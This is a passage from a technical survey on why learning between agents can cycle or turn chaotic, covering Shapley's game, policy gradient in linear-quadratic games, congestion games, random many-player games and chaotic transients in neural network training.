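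Because of this growth, the time average fails to converge too. When a run ends, it makes up about 32% of all play so far, however long the game has lasted, so the frequencies never stop moving, and each action's frequency eventually swings between about 0.13 and 0.59. In matching pennies, by contrast, every lap of continuous-time fictitious play takes the same amount of time, so each new lap has less weight in the average, which converges.

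Shapley's proof covers a class of games whose payoffs have the same order as these, with any rule for breaking ties. He noted that it also extends to players who move alternately. Krishna and Sjöström later proved a broader result in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (1998), that in general fictitious play cannot converge cyclically to a mixed equilibrium at which both players use more than two actions.

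Both players earn more by cycling than they would at the equilibrium. In each of the six cells they visit, exactly one player earns 1, so together they earn 1 a round instead of ⅔. In the long run, each player's average payoff swings between about 0.41 and 0.59, above the ⅓ each would earn at the equilibrium.

The replicator dynamics behave similarly. The strategies approach a heteroclinic cycle that visits the same six cells in the same order, staying longer at each one than at the last. *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation* (Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, 1995) compared the time averages of these dynamics with the path of continuous fictitious play. In Shapley's game, both approach the same hexagon, now called the Shapley polygon. Average regret still goes to zero, but low regret brings the time averages to equilibrium only in zero-sum games and some other special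 cases, which do not include Shapley's game.

*Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2008) proposed the time average of the Shapley polygon, or TASP, as a prediction for play in such games. It applies to players who give more weight to recent observations. Their cycles stop getting longer, so average play can settle even though their beliefs keep cycling. In the example above, symmetry puts this average at ⅓ for each action, the same as at the equilibrium, so a developer who looked only at each player's average would not notice that the players never use three of the nine cells.

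### Testing a cycle with the preference graph

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a general test for whether a cycle is stable. The test uses the preference graph, which has one node for every combination of pure actions. An arrow leads from one node to another if a single player can make that change by switching actions without lowering their own payoff, and the arrow's weight is the player's gain. Shapley's game has nine nodes. If the payoffs in the three empty cells are set slightly below zero, which removes the ties, the other six nodes form a ring with no arrow leading out. This ring is a sink equilibrium, a set of nodes that the players can move around in but never leave.

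A sequence of nodes is stable if trajectories from a region of starting points follow it forever and all approach the same limiting path. The second condition excludes neutral orbits. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a sequence is stable under the replicator dynamics exactly when it is stable under best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play.

Their test tracks w, the list of total payoffs that each action would have earned. Under best-response dynamics, w grows at a constant rate u while play stays at one node. A player switches when another action's total catches up, so the waiting time τ is the current gap divided by the speed at which it closes. The totals at the switch are w + τu, which can be written as a matrix times w because τ is proportional to the gap. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in a cycle gives a single matrix for the whole lap. This matrix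 has only one row for each action of each player, or six rows in Shapley's game.

The cycle is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue λ that is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if play that starts from its eigenvector follows the cycle in the right order and spends a positive time at every node. Then λ is greater than 1, and each lap lasts λ times as long as the previous one. In Shapley's game, λ is θ⁶, or about 9.9. In matching pennies, λ is 1 and the cycle is neutral. The same is true of every four-node cycle that players can follow indefinitely, because its nodes form a two-by-two game that is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game.

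Any ring of more than four nodes with no arrow leading out is stable, whatever the weights on its arrows. A small change in payoffs therefore cannot destroy such a cycle if every arrow keeps its direction. This holds for games with any number of players, including James Jordan's 1993 game with three players and two actions each. The ring is also an attractor of the replicator dynamics, meaning that it draws in every nearby starting point. Most other stable cycles attract a region of starting points, but not every nearby one.

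The test checks a given candidate cycle in time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle, but a candidate can revisit nodes and has no fixed maximum length. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to decide whether a game has one.

The replicator dynamics preserve volume in the space of score differences for every finite game, so no attractor can lie in the interior, and a stable cycle cannot be a smooth interior loop like the one in the Hopf model. A cycle can attract only if the score differences grow without limit, which pushes the strategies towards the boundary. In Shapley's game, training for ten times as long would then add only about one lap. The players could spend the last third of a run on a single pair of actions, and training would appear to have converged.

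### Policy gradient in linear-quadratic games

Smooth stable cycles do occur with policy gradients. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, studied several controllers that act on one shared system. The system's state z, a list of numbers, follows

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_N u_N(t)

where u_i is player i's control input and the matrices A and B_i are fixed. Each player uses a linear policy, u_i = −K_i z, and pays a cost at every step that is quadratic in the state and in its own input. The players share an interest in keeping the system stable, since otherwise their costs are infinite, but they may care about different parts of the state. All players adjust the entries of K_i at the same time by following the exact gradients of their own total costs.

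With one player, this method converges to the optimal policy. With several players, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the fixed points of gradient play are exactly the Nash equilibria, provided the starting states vary in every direction. However, if an equilibrium is a saddle point, players who start with random policies near it miss it with probability 1, because the nearby initial policies that lead to it have zero total volume.

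To see how often this happens, they generated two-player games with a two-dimensional state and one input per player, which gives each player two parameters. For each setting of the other parameters, they drew 1,000 matrices A with entries uniform between 0 and 1, and checked the eigenvalues at a Nash equilibrium of each game. Between 0% and 25% of the games had a saddle point there, depending on the setting.

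These percentages are rough and describe only one family of games. Mazumdar and colleagues say that at least 5% of games had a saddle point at every setting they tried with b = 0, where b is an entry of B₂. But they also say they found no saddle points when they varied b from −0.5 to 0.5 with the other parameters fixed. The two ranges appear to overlap at one setting, where both statements can be true only if the second search skipped b = 0.

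They then ran policy gradient in two of the games, starting within a distance of 0.25 of the equilibrium and using a learning rate of 0.05. In both games the players moved away from the equilibrium and settled into a limit cycle, and different starting points led to the same cycle. A limit cycle also appeared in a three-player game. The theorem shows only that the players avoid the equilibrium, so the evidence for these cycles is numerical. A smaller learning rate would not restore convergence, because the unstable eigenvalues have positive real parts.

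In the sign convention used here, the eigenvalues of the second game are −9.76, −0.54 and 0.01 ± 0.08i. The small positive real part of the complex pair suggests that this game lies just past a Hopf bifurcation, though Mazumdar and colleagues did not vary a parameter to find where the cycle first appears. The first game has only real eigenvalues, −10.88, −2.02, 0.06 and 0.21, so the players leave the equilibrium without spiralling.

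The time average of the players' parameters did not converge to the equilibrium in either game. Mazumdar and colleagues suggest this may be because the equilibrium is a saddle point instead of a neutral centre, but leave the question open. In any case, a cycle's average need not equal an equilibrium when the costs are nonlinear in the parameters.

Zero-sum games are the easier case here. The curvature of each player's own cost damps the rotation, so a Nash equilibrium cannot be a saddle point of this kind. *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) proves that three methods also converge to the equilibrium when they start far from it. Unlike simultaneous gradient play, these methods are nested, with one player's optimisation running inside each step of the other's.

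Mazumdar and colleagues' 2019 result concerns linear policies with exact gradients. They expected the same problem in more complex settings, such as deep reinforcement learning, but did not test neural networks. Later work has found conditions under which learning converges. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) cites a 2023 paper by Hambly, Xu and Yang, who proved that natural policy gradient, a rescaled version of policy gradient, converges in general-sum games with a finite horizon and enough noise in the system. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) analyses independent gradient descent when each player's policy depends on its own state. It uses the idea of an α-potential game, in which one shared function tracks every player's gains to within an error α. Neither result contradicts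 the counterexamples, because both change the setting.

Another option is to change the algorithm. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Guan, Salizzoni and colleagues, 2024) tests policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policies and improving them. In the experiments, it converged much faster than policy-gradient methods and depended less on the initial policies. These results are numerical and do not guarantee convergence in every game.

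### Zero-sum games with memory

Even when interests are completely opposed, neutral orbits can disappear if the agents remember past moves. In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023) studied repeated games in which each player can base its choice on the last n rounds. If each player has two actions and remembers one round, there are four possible memories, so each player learns four probabilities instead of one. A player's long-run payoff is then a complicated nonlinear function of all eight probabilities.

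Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in such games, if neither player has a dominant action, memory does not change the equilibrium. In matching pennies, both players should still show heads with probability ½, whatever happened in the previous round. But memory does change how they learn. Very close to the equilibrium, each of the four pairs of probabilities circles independently, as in the game without memory. Slightly farther from it, the pairs begin to affect one another, and the function that kept the orbits closed no longer exists.

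When Fujimoto and colleagues simulated matching pennies with a memory of one round, the strategies gradually drifted outwards from their circles. They solved the continuous-time equations with an accurate numerical method, so finite steps are unlikely to have caused the drift. They also ran games with three and four actions and with other memory lengths. In all of them, the distance from the equilibrium grew and the probabilities spent longer and longer near 0 or 1, as in a heteroclinic cycle. These additional runs used simple discrete updates with a step size of 0.01. Such updates push play towards the boundary even without memory, so they may account for part of the drift.

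Fujimoto and colleagues add that heteroclinic cycles generally fail to converge even on average, though they did not measure the averages in these games. Shapley's game shows that the average keeps moving if each pause is longer than the one before by a fixed factor, because the latest pause then always takes up a substantial share of the history. If the pauses lengthen more slowly, the average may still converge.

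The cycles with memory are also less regular than Shapley's. In one test, Fujimoto and colleagues started two runs with every probability at 0.8, except that one probability was 0.801 in the second run. The runs stayed close together until about time 320 but were very different by time 420. The gap grew mostly when the strategies were near the boundary.

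## How learning between agents becomes chaotic

The two runs of matching pennies with memory diverged in a space of eight probabilities. Without memory there are only two probabilities, so the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem rules out chaos in continuous time.

### Dimension and influence

In continuous time, the current strategies determine the direction of movement, so two different paths can never cross. Suppose a path in the plane returns close to a point it passed earlier. Its last lap, together with a short line joining the two nearby points, forms a closed barrier. The path cannot cross its own track, and the flow crosses the short line in only one direction. The laps must therefore keep spiralling inward or keep spiralling outward, and they settle towards a simple pattern, such as a single point or a repeating loop.

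Czechowski and Piliouras (2022), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning*, state the resulting theorem for smooth planar systems with finitely many fixed points. A bounded path can approach only a fixed point, a periodic orbit, or a set of fixed points joined by paths. A path in three dimensions can pass over or under its earlier track, and a discrete update can jump across it.

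Learning can avoid chaos even in higher dimensions. Czechowski and Piliouras prove that the same three outcomes are the only possible ones, for any number of players and any payoffs, if each player has two actions and a payoff affected by at most one other player. The players must form a connected network and learn by continuous-time follow-the-regularized-leader, with a smooth regularizer that keeps probabilities away from 0 and 1. The replicator dynamics are one such learning rule.

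In such a network, tracing influences backwards from any player leads either to a player whom nobody affects or to a single ring in which each player reacts only to the one before. A payoff advantage is linear in the predecessor's probability, so a rise in that probability always pushes the next player in the same direction. Mallet-Paret and Smith proved earlier that rings of this kind behave like planar systems in the long run, however many members they have. Players outside the ring respond to it without affecting it, and they add no new kind of behaviour.

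Learning can produce more complicated motion when some players react to more than one other player. In *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning* (Czechowski and Piliouras, 2023), six players play a version of matching pennies in which two of them each react to two others. From some starting points, the strategies of two pairs of players end up cycling at different speeds, in a ratio of about √2 to 1 for small orbits. The joint motion then never exactly repeats, but it is not chaotic, because nearby paths do not separate exponentially.

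They also reproduce a three-player example by Peixe and Rodrigues that has a chaotic attractor. In this example, each player's incentives depend partly on its own mixed strategy, as they would if each player were a population whose members also interacted with one another. The attractor could not exist without this self-interaction, because the replicator dynamics preserve volume in ordinary finite games.

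### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

If two players each have three actions, their strategies have four independent probabilities in total. In a zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, the conserved divergence confines each path to a three-dimensional surface, where chaos is still possible.

Sato, Akiyama and Farmer reported one of the first examples of chaotic learning between agents in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (2002), using rock-paper-scissors. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as Hamiltonian chaos, with positive Lyapunov exponents even though the players' interests are completely opposed. The paths are still recurrent, but neighbouring ones can separate exponentially between returns.

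The conserved divergence also limits how far play can move from the equilibrium. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* plots three replicator trajectories for rock-paper-scissors, and the one that starts near the equilibrium stays near it.

A small change in the payoffs can remove this limit. Suppose a win pays 1, a loss pays −1, and a tie pays ε₁ to one player and ε₂ to the other. Under the replicator dynamics, the divergence from equal probabilities, summed over both players, changes at the rate

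(ε₁ + ε₂)(m − ⅓)

where m is the current probability of a tie. If ε₁ = −ε₂, the game is zero-sum and the divergence stays constant. Otherwise it can rise and fall, and nothing prevents play from drifting towards the boundary. If irregular motion ended in this way, it would be a chaotic transient.

### Two routes and a large population

Finite steps can produce chaos with a single variable, even when the players' interests are aligned. For example, a population of drivers of total size Q chooses between two routes every day. A share x takes route 1, where the travel time is c₁Qx, and the rest take route 2, where it is c₂Q(1 − x). Each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. This congestion game is also a potential game, because a driver who switches to the faster route always lowers the same convex function. The function's minimum is the equilibrium, where the travel times are equal and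 the share on route 1 is b = c₂/(c₁ + c₂).

If everyone uses multiplicative weights with learning rate η, each driver multiplies the weight of a route by exp(−η × cost). The share on route 1 then becomes

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)exp(a(x − b))),  a = ηQ(c₁ + c₂)

It is easier to see what this does by taking the log-odds of x:

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b)

Each day, the log-odds of choosing route 1 fall in proportion to how overcrowded it was. Near the equilibrium b, a small change in the log-odds changes x by b(1 − b) times as much, so a small displacement δ from equilibrium becomes (1 − ab(1 − b))δ the next day.

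For small a, this factor lies between 0 and 1 and the drivers approach the equilibrium steadily. As a grows, the factor turns negative, so too many drivers switch and the imbalance changes sides each day. It still shrinks until the factor reaches −1, at

a = 2/(b(1 − b))

which is 8 for b = 0.5 and about 9.5 for b = 0.3. Beyond that value, each overshoot is larger than the last. A single learner descending a parabola faces the same kind of limit, since gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2.

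Doubling the population has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. With twice as many drivers, the same imbalance in shares produces twice the difference in costs, and every driver reacts to it at once. If c₁ + c₂ = 1, b = 0.3 and η = 0.01, the equilibrium loses stability when the population Q passes about 952. Population size matters because costs grow with the number of drivers on a route. If costs depended only on the share of drivers on each route, Q would not affect stability.

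### Period doubling and Li–Yorke chaos

Just past the threshold, the drivers settle into a two-day cycle. With b = 0.5 and a = 10, the share on route 1 alternates between about 0.855 and 0.145. This cycle remains stable however large a becomes if the routes are identical, but if they differ, increasing a further can destabilise it, as happened with the equilibrium, and a four-day cycle replaces it. Cycles of eight days, sixteen days and so on follow at ever closer values of a, until the motion becomes chaotic, in a sequence called a period-doubling cascade.

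Most proofs about this game use a definition of chaos named after Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. Two starting points form a Li–Yorke pair if their paths come arbitrarily close together infinitely often, but also move at least some fixed distance apart infinitely often. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points in which every two distinct points form such a pair. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous map of an interval into itself is chaotic in this sense if it has a cycle of period three.

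The two-route game has a period-three cycle at b = 0.3 and a = 20. If 87.1% of drivers take route 1 today, 0.007% will take it tomorrow, 2.9% the day after, and 87.1% again three days from now. By the theorem, the game is therefore Li–Yorke chaotic at these values.

A developer who ran this example might still see a regular cycle. By the log-odds formula, each full cycle multiplies a small displacement by the product of the factors 1 − ax(1 − x) for the days in the cycle. Here the product is about −0.54, so displacements shrink by almost half every three days. The cycle is stable, with a Lyapunov exponent of about −0.2 per day. The uncountable set still exists, but it may occupy so little of the interval that a random start almost never lands in it. A proof of Li–Yorke chaos is therefore weaker evidence about a typical run than a positive Lyapunov exponent measured on that run.

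The three shares in the cycle average exactly 0.3, the equilibrium value. Over n days, the log-odds change by −a times the sum of the daily differences x − b. If x stays away from 0 and 1, the log-odds are bounded, so this sum is bounded too. The average of x therefore approaches the equilibrium b, whether the daily shares settle, cycle or behave chaotically.

### Populations of fast and slow learners

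Earlier results on this game assumed that all agents start with the same strategy and learn at the same rate. Bielawski and colleagues show that chaos can still occur in a varied population, where some agents switch strategies quickly and others slowly.

In their model, type i makes up a share μ_i of the population, chooses route 1 with probability x_i and learns at rate a_i. Only the total flow on route 1, x̄ = Σμ_i x_i, affects costs. Any combination of strategies with x̄ = b is an equilibrium, so with two or more types there are infinitely many equilibria. The starting strategies and learning rates determine which one the population can reach.

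The proof reduces all the types to one variable. Let s be the running total of x̄ − b since learning began. The log-odds of type i always equal their starting value minus a_i s, so s determines every type's strategy. It follows the rule

s′ = s + x̄(s) − b

which is a map of the line, whether there are two types or a thousand. Its slope at the equilibrium is 1 − Σμ_i a_i x_i(1 − x_i), so the equilibrium is stable when this weighted sum of learning rates is below 2 and unstable when it is above 2. Slow learners can therefore offset fast ones up to a point.

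Bielawski and colleagues prove that the population converges if all types learn slowly enough. If the routes differ and all types learn fast enough, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic. In one example, two equally large types start at 0.2 and 0.6, b is 0.3, and their learning rates are σ and 3σ. The slope formula puts the loss of stability at σ ≈ 4.6. Their simulations, up to σ = 14, show convergence at low σ and a mixture of cycles and chaos at higher σ.

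They also simulated 999 types with learning rates from 6 to 42. After 20,000 rounds, individual types' strategies were still changing erratically from round to round, but the average costs of the two routes had converged quickly. The average total flow always converges to b, but a single type's average strategy may converge to something other than its equilibrium strategy, which a developer who checked only the population average would miss.

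### Adaptive learning rates

Another possible remedy is to let agents adjust their learning rates. A heuristic called Win or Learn Fast raises an agent's rate when the agent is losing and lowers it when the agent is winning. It stabilises gradient learning in two-player, two-action games, but each agent has to know an equilibrium strategy in advance.

*Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in the two-route game. The agents track the average cost difference between the routes, weighted by the learning rate at each step. They take small steps when one route has been clearly better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the routes have been about equally good, to explore.

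The average difference approaches zero even when the daily difference does not. The argument about log-odds still applies when a varies, so the weighted average of x − b approaches zero as long as the shares stay away from 0 and 1. The learning rate then converges to the value the rule assigns to a difference of zero, even though drivers may still be swinging violently between the routes. If the rule is meant to encourage exploration when the difference is zero, that value is the highest rate it allows.

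Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues prove that the adaptive system is Li–Yorke chaotic if b ≠ 0.5 and the lowest permitted rate is above a threshold that depends on b. The period-three theorem requires the same map at every step, so they instead find two separate intervals such that the limiting map stretches each one across both within two steps. If the intervals are labelled 0 and 1, every sequence of 0s and 1s has a path that visits them in that order. Two sequences that agree infinitely often and differ infinitely often give two starting points whose paths repeatedly meet and separate.

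The result extends to other adaptive rules whose rates converge uniformly to a high enough constant. It does not cover rules that let the rate fall towards zero, or below the level at which the equilibrium becomes stable.

In their simulations with b = 0.4, nearby settings can produce very different behaviour. As the limiting rate rises, the equilibrium gives way to a period-doubling cascade, then to alternating ranges of chaotic and periodic behaviour. At a limiting rate of 26.85, a chaotic attractor and a periodic one coexist. From a starting share of 0.2, the adaptive rule led to the chaotic attractor, while multiplicative weights with a fixed rate of 26.85 led to the periodic one. Adaptation can therefore change which attractor a run reaches without removing the chaotic one. At a limiting rate of 20.93, a run that started at 0.795 was chaotic for a while and then became periodic.

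### When chaos is costly

In the two-route game, the average travel time on each route converges to its equilibrium value, but drivers still spend longer travelling than they would at equilibrium, because many of them take a route on days when crowding makes it slow and few take it on days when it is fast.

The extra cost has a simple form. From the definition that Bielawski and colleagues use for social cost, and the fact that the average flow is b, it follows that

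average cost ÷ equilibrium cost = 1 + Var(x̄)/(b(1 − b))

where Var(x̄) is the variance of the total flow over time. For the two-day cycle between 0.855 and 0.145, drivers pay about 50% more than at equilibrium. For the three-day cycle at a = 20, they pay about 78% more. The increase cannot exceed 100%, because a share that averages b has a variance of at most b(1 − b).

This formula also explains why average cost sometimes fell when the dynamics became chaotic in simulations by Bielawski and colleagues, a result they call surprising. The average cost still stayed above the equilibrium cost. Average cost depends on the size of the swings, not their regularity, so it is lower for a chaotic path with moderate swings than for a periodic one with large swings.

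In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, both players' average payoffs converge to what they would earn at equilibrium even when play is chaotic, because regret per unit of time goes to zero under the replicator dynamics. But in the two-route game, the learning rate is fixed and regret can remain large.

Failure to converge can raise payoffs, as it does in Shapley's game. For rings of two-action players, Czechowski and Piliouras prove that the average total payoff is at least that of the worst Nash equilibrium, under a condition on the payoffs that still holds after small changes to them. In one of their examples, three players each earn nothing for matching the player before them and either 1 or 8, depending on the action, for differing. They earn about 2.7 in total at the mixed equilibrium, but almost all starting points lead to a cycle along the boundary, where they earn 9. These rings are never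 chaotic, but the argument does not depend on the path being regular. It uses only low regret and the fact that no opponent can push a player's payoff below its equilibrium level.

### Random games with many players

The examples above show that chaos is possible in particular games. To estimate how common it is, several researchers have generated games at random and simulated learning in them.

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies games in which each of p players has N actions. The researchers draw every payoff from a normal distribution and keep the payoffs fixed while the players learn. A parameter Γ sets how the players' payoffs are correlated. At Γ = −1 the payoffs sum to zero, at Γ = 0 they are independent, and at Γ = p − 1 all players receive the same payoff.

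The players use experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule from behavioural economics. Each player keeps a score for every action. At each step, it reduces the old scores by a fraction α and adds the payoff each action would have earned against the others' current strategies. It then plays each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × score). A small α means a long memory, and a large β makes play sensitive to small differences in score. When α and β are both small, the rule approximates the replicator dynamics with an added pull, of strength α/β, towards playing all actions equally.

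Galla and Farmer studied the two-player case in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2013). As Sanders and colleagues summarise it, players with short memories and strongly opposed interests converged to a unique fixed point. Players with long memories and less strongly opposed interests went into limit cycles or chaos. With long memories and positively correlated payoffs, there were many stable fixed points, and the starting strategies determined which one the players reached.

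Sanders and colleagues found the same broad pattern with more players. In their examples with three players, 20 actions, Γ = −0.5 and β = 0.05, a run with α = 0.1 settled quickly, one with α = 0.038 ended in a limit cycle, and one with α = 0.037 was chaotic. At α = 0.01 the chaos was high-dimensional, and the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

They then used methods from the physics of disordered materials to calculate where the unique fixed point loses stability as N goes to infinity. At Γ = 0, this happens when

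α/β = √(e(p − 1))

where e ≈ 2.718. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 2.33 for three and 4.95 for ten, so players need to forget faster and faster to converge. For negative Γ, the unstable region also grows with p and eventually covers any fixed value of α/β. In two-player zero-sum games, any amount of forgetting stabilises the fixed point. Chaos like that in rock-paper-scissors therefore appears only in the limit of perfect memory. With three or more players, zero-sum games can be chaotic even when the players forget.

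The simulations test this calculation only in small games, because the number of payoffs grows so quickly that ten players with ten actions each would need 10¹¹ of them. The main comparison used 50 actions for two players but only four for five players. The theory agreed well with the simulations for two players, but for five it consistently overestimated the range of α in which learning fails to converge.

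Their test for chaos was also indirect. They labelled a run chaotic if it had not reached a fixed point or a recognisable cycle after 500,000 steps, so some of these runs could have been long transients. They say that Lyapunov exponents confirmed chaos in most of these cases, but do not report the values.

### From random games to structured ones

Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players, but they assume that β grows with the number of players and actions. When many opponents mix over many actions, the random payoffs largely average out, and a player's actions all earn nearly the same. To keep learning meaningful, they multiply β by √(N^(p−1)). The threshold above uses the value of β before this multiplication.

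Without the adjustment, adding players would make learning more stable. With independent payoffs, ten actions and α = 0.01, the formula implies that two players become unstable when their actual sensitivity to payoffs exceeds about 0.02, while five players become unstable only above about 0.30. If sensitivity stayed fixed, players would converge once there were enough of them, but only to nearly random play. The result therefore applies to players who remain sensitive enough to tell their actions apart.

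The number of players does not determine whether learning becomes chaotic in structured games either. A network can have thousands of players and still never become chaotic in continuous time if each player has two actions and reacts to at most one other. At the other extreme, every player's payoff in a random game depends on what everyone else does. Real systems such as supply chains and road networks often fall between the two.

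The two-route game becomes unstable as its population grows, but for a different reason. Its players have aligned interests and would converge if they learned in continuous time. The instability comes from learning in finite steps, which Sanders and colleagues exclude from their theory by taking the continuous-time limit. A smaller learning rate restores convergence in the two-route game, but in a random game with opposed interests, reducing α and β together only slows the chaos down.

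Sanders and colleagues cite a study by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer that examined six learning algorithms and reached similar conclusions. Both studies looked at generic games, so they estimate how often learning is chaotic across random payoff tables. They do not establish how often it is chaotic in the games that developers use for training, whose rules create strong regularities in the payoffs.

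In random-game studies, each player can also adjust the probability of every action separately, while a neural network's weights affect its behaviour in many situations at once. Czechowski and Piliouras acknowledge a similar limit on their theorem, which allows any number of agents but gives each only one probability to learn. This makes the theorem unsuitable for deep learning with many parameters.

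## Chaotic transients in training neural networks

Some of the random-game runs that Sanders and colleagues counted as chaotic might have converged if the simulations had lasted longer. The same ambiguity arises when one neural network trains alone, because gradient descent with a large learning rate can move the weights chaotically for a while before they converge.

### Gradient descent in a double well

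Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, begin with a model that has a single weight w and the loss V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2. This loss has two valleys, or wells, with minima at w = −1 and w = 1 and a ridge between them at w = 0. Gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w′ = (1 + η)w − ηw³

Near either minimum, each step multiplies a small displacement by 1 − 2η. As in the two-route game, stability ends when this factor reaches −1, here at η = 1. The weight stays bounded because the sides of the well get steeper and push it back. At η = 1.1, it ends up alternating between about 1.116 and 0.815, or between about −1.116 and −0.815 in the other well.

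*The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) works out what happens at higher learning rates. The two-step cycle loses stability at η = √5 − 1 (about 1.24). A period-doubling cascade follows, like the one in the two-route game, and leads to chaos within a single well. At about 1.60, the chaotic regions of the two wells merge and the weight begins to cross the ridge. At η = 2, the weight wanders over the whole interval from −√2 to √2, and the gap between two nearby runs triples at each step on average, a Lyapunov exponent of ln 3 (about 1.10).

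This cascade into chaos can also occur without a second well. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) finds it in logistic regression, a standard classification method whose loss is convex.

### Chaos that ends

At η ≈ 1.831, the double well has a stable cycle of four values: 0.718, 1.355, −0.718, −1.355. Almost every starting weight between −1.44 and 1.44 ends up on this cycle, but most first move irregularly across both wells, for roughly 25 steps on average.

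A chaotic saddle, a chaotic set that does not attract, causes this wandering. *Local characterization of transient chaos on finite times in open systems* (2020) describes it as infinitely many unstable periodic orbits that together have zero volume. A typical path approaches the set, switches irregularly between the neighbourhoods of different orbits, and then leaves.

Chaos can also end in divergence. At η = 2 it lasts forever from almost every starting weight. Just above 2, the weight eventually overshoots so far that every later step takes it further out, without limit. This can happen only from narrow windows around w = ±0.71, whose width is proportional to √(η − 2). The average chaotic phase therefore lasts about 2.7/√(η − 2) steps, which is 270 steps at η = 2.0001 and 2,700 at η = 2.000001. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) derives the same inverse-square-root law for the logistic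 map, a standard one-variable model of chaos.

A single run of 1,000 steps could therefore look the same at η = 2, where chaos is permanent, and at η = 2.000001, where it is not. *Chaotic saddles in a generalized Lorenz model of magnetoconvection* (2020) describes the same problem in a model of fluid motion, where long transients can hide the true attractor. Repeating the run from many starting points helps, because at η = 2.000001 the chaos would end within the first 1,000 steps in about 30% of runs. But if it doesn't end in any run, the developer learns only that the average transient is probably much longer than the runs.

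Transients may also be longer in larger systems. *Stable chaos* (2009) reports that in some chains of coupled units, the average transient grows exponentially with the length of the chain. A neural network has far more dimensions than these chains, but it is unclear whether transients in its training also grow exponentially with its size.

### Why the exponent has to be a finite-time one

The usual Lyapunov exponent is an average over infinite time, so the settled phase determines its value however long the transient was. At η ≈ 1.831 it is negative, even though nearby runs separate exponentially while they wander. A finite-time exponent covers only the period of interest:

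Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ)/d(0))

where d(t) is the distance between two runs that start almost together. The period τ has to end before the gap becomes as large as the region the runs move in, because the gap then stops growing and a longer average would understate the rate.

This measurement can distinguish chaos from motion that only looks chaotic. In *stable chaos*, for example, transients are long and irregular, but every exponent is negative, so nearby paths converge throughout.

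A finite-time exponent can be positive without chaos. Suppose two runs in the double well start 10⁻⁸ on either side of the ridge, with η = 0.1. The gap between them grows by about 10% a step for nearly 200 steps, then levels off when they reach different minima. Chaos also produces exponential growth followed by saturation, but here each run only descends to a minimum.

### The edge of stability

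The threshold at η = 1 has an equivalent in neural networks. The sharpness of the loss is its curvature in the most curved direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Small displacements in that direction grow once the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the same limit as for gradient descent on a parabola. The double well has curvature 2 at its minima, so its threshold is η = 1.

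Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that successful training often does not stay below this limit, as *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca, 2023) recounts. When every step uses the whole training set, sharpness rises until it reaches the limit and then fluctuates around it. The loss becomes unstable from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

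Training at the edge of stability need not be chaotic. The two-step cycle at η = 1.1 lies beyond the edge and is regular. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026), a company preprint, reports a small transformer that trained with several Hessian eigenvalues 5% to 14% above 2/η, while the curvature along the step equalled 2/η. Curvature along the step has this value whenever each step reverses the one before. In the double well, the average curvature between the two points of the cycle is also 2/η. Sharpness above 2/η can therefore accompany a steady oscillation with no net movement.

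### Chaos while learning to read digits

Jiménez-González and colleagues then looked for chaos in a real network. They trained it to classify handwritten digits, using 60,000 small images from the MNIST dataset. The network had one hidden layer of 64 units and 50,890 adjustable parameters. They used the whole training set at every step and kept the learning rate constant. There was no randomness after initialization, so the starting weights determined the entire run.

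For each learning rate, they took a set of starting networks, 50 in their main example, and trained each one alongside copies in which every weight was shifted by a small random amount, at most 10⁻⁸ in the example they plot. They measured the distance between two networks as the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. They averaged this distance over the copies, calculated the finite-time exponent for each starting network, and then averaged the exponents.

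At a learning rate of 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 epochs (passes through the training set) and then levelled off. The average exponent was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled every epoch. Over 30 epochs, that rate multiplies the distance by about 700 million, enough to turn a shift of 10⁻⁸ into a difference as large as the weights.

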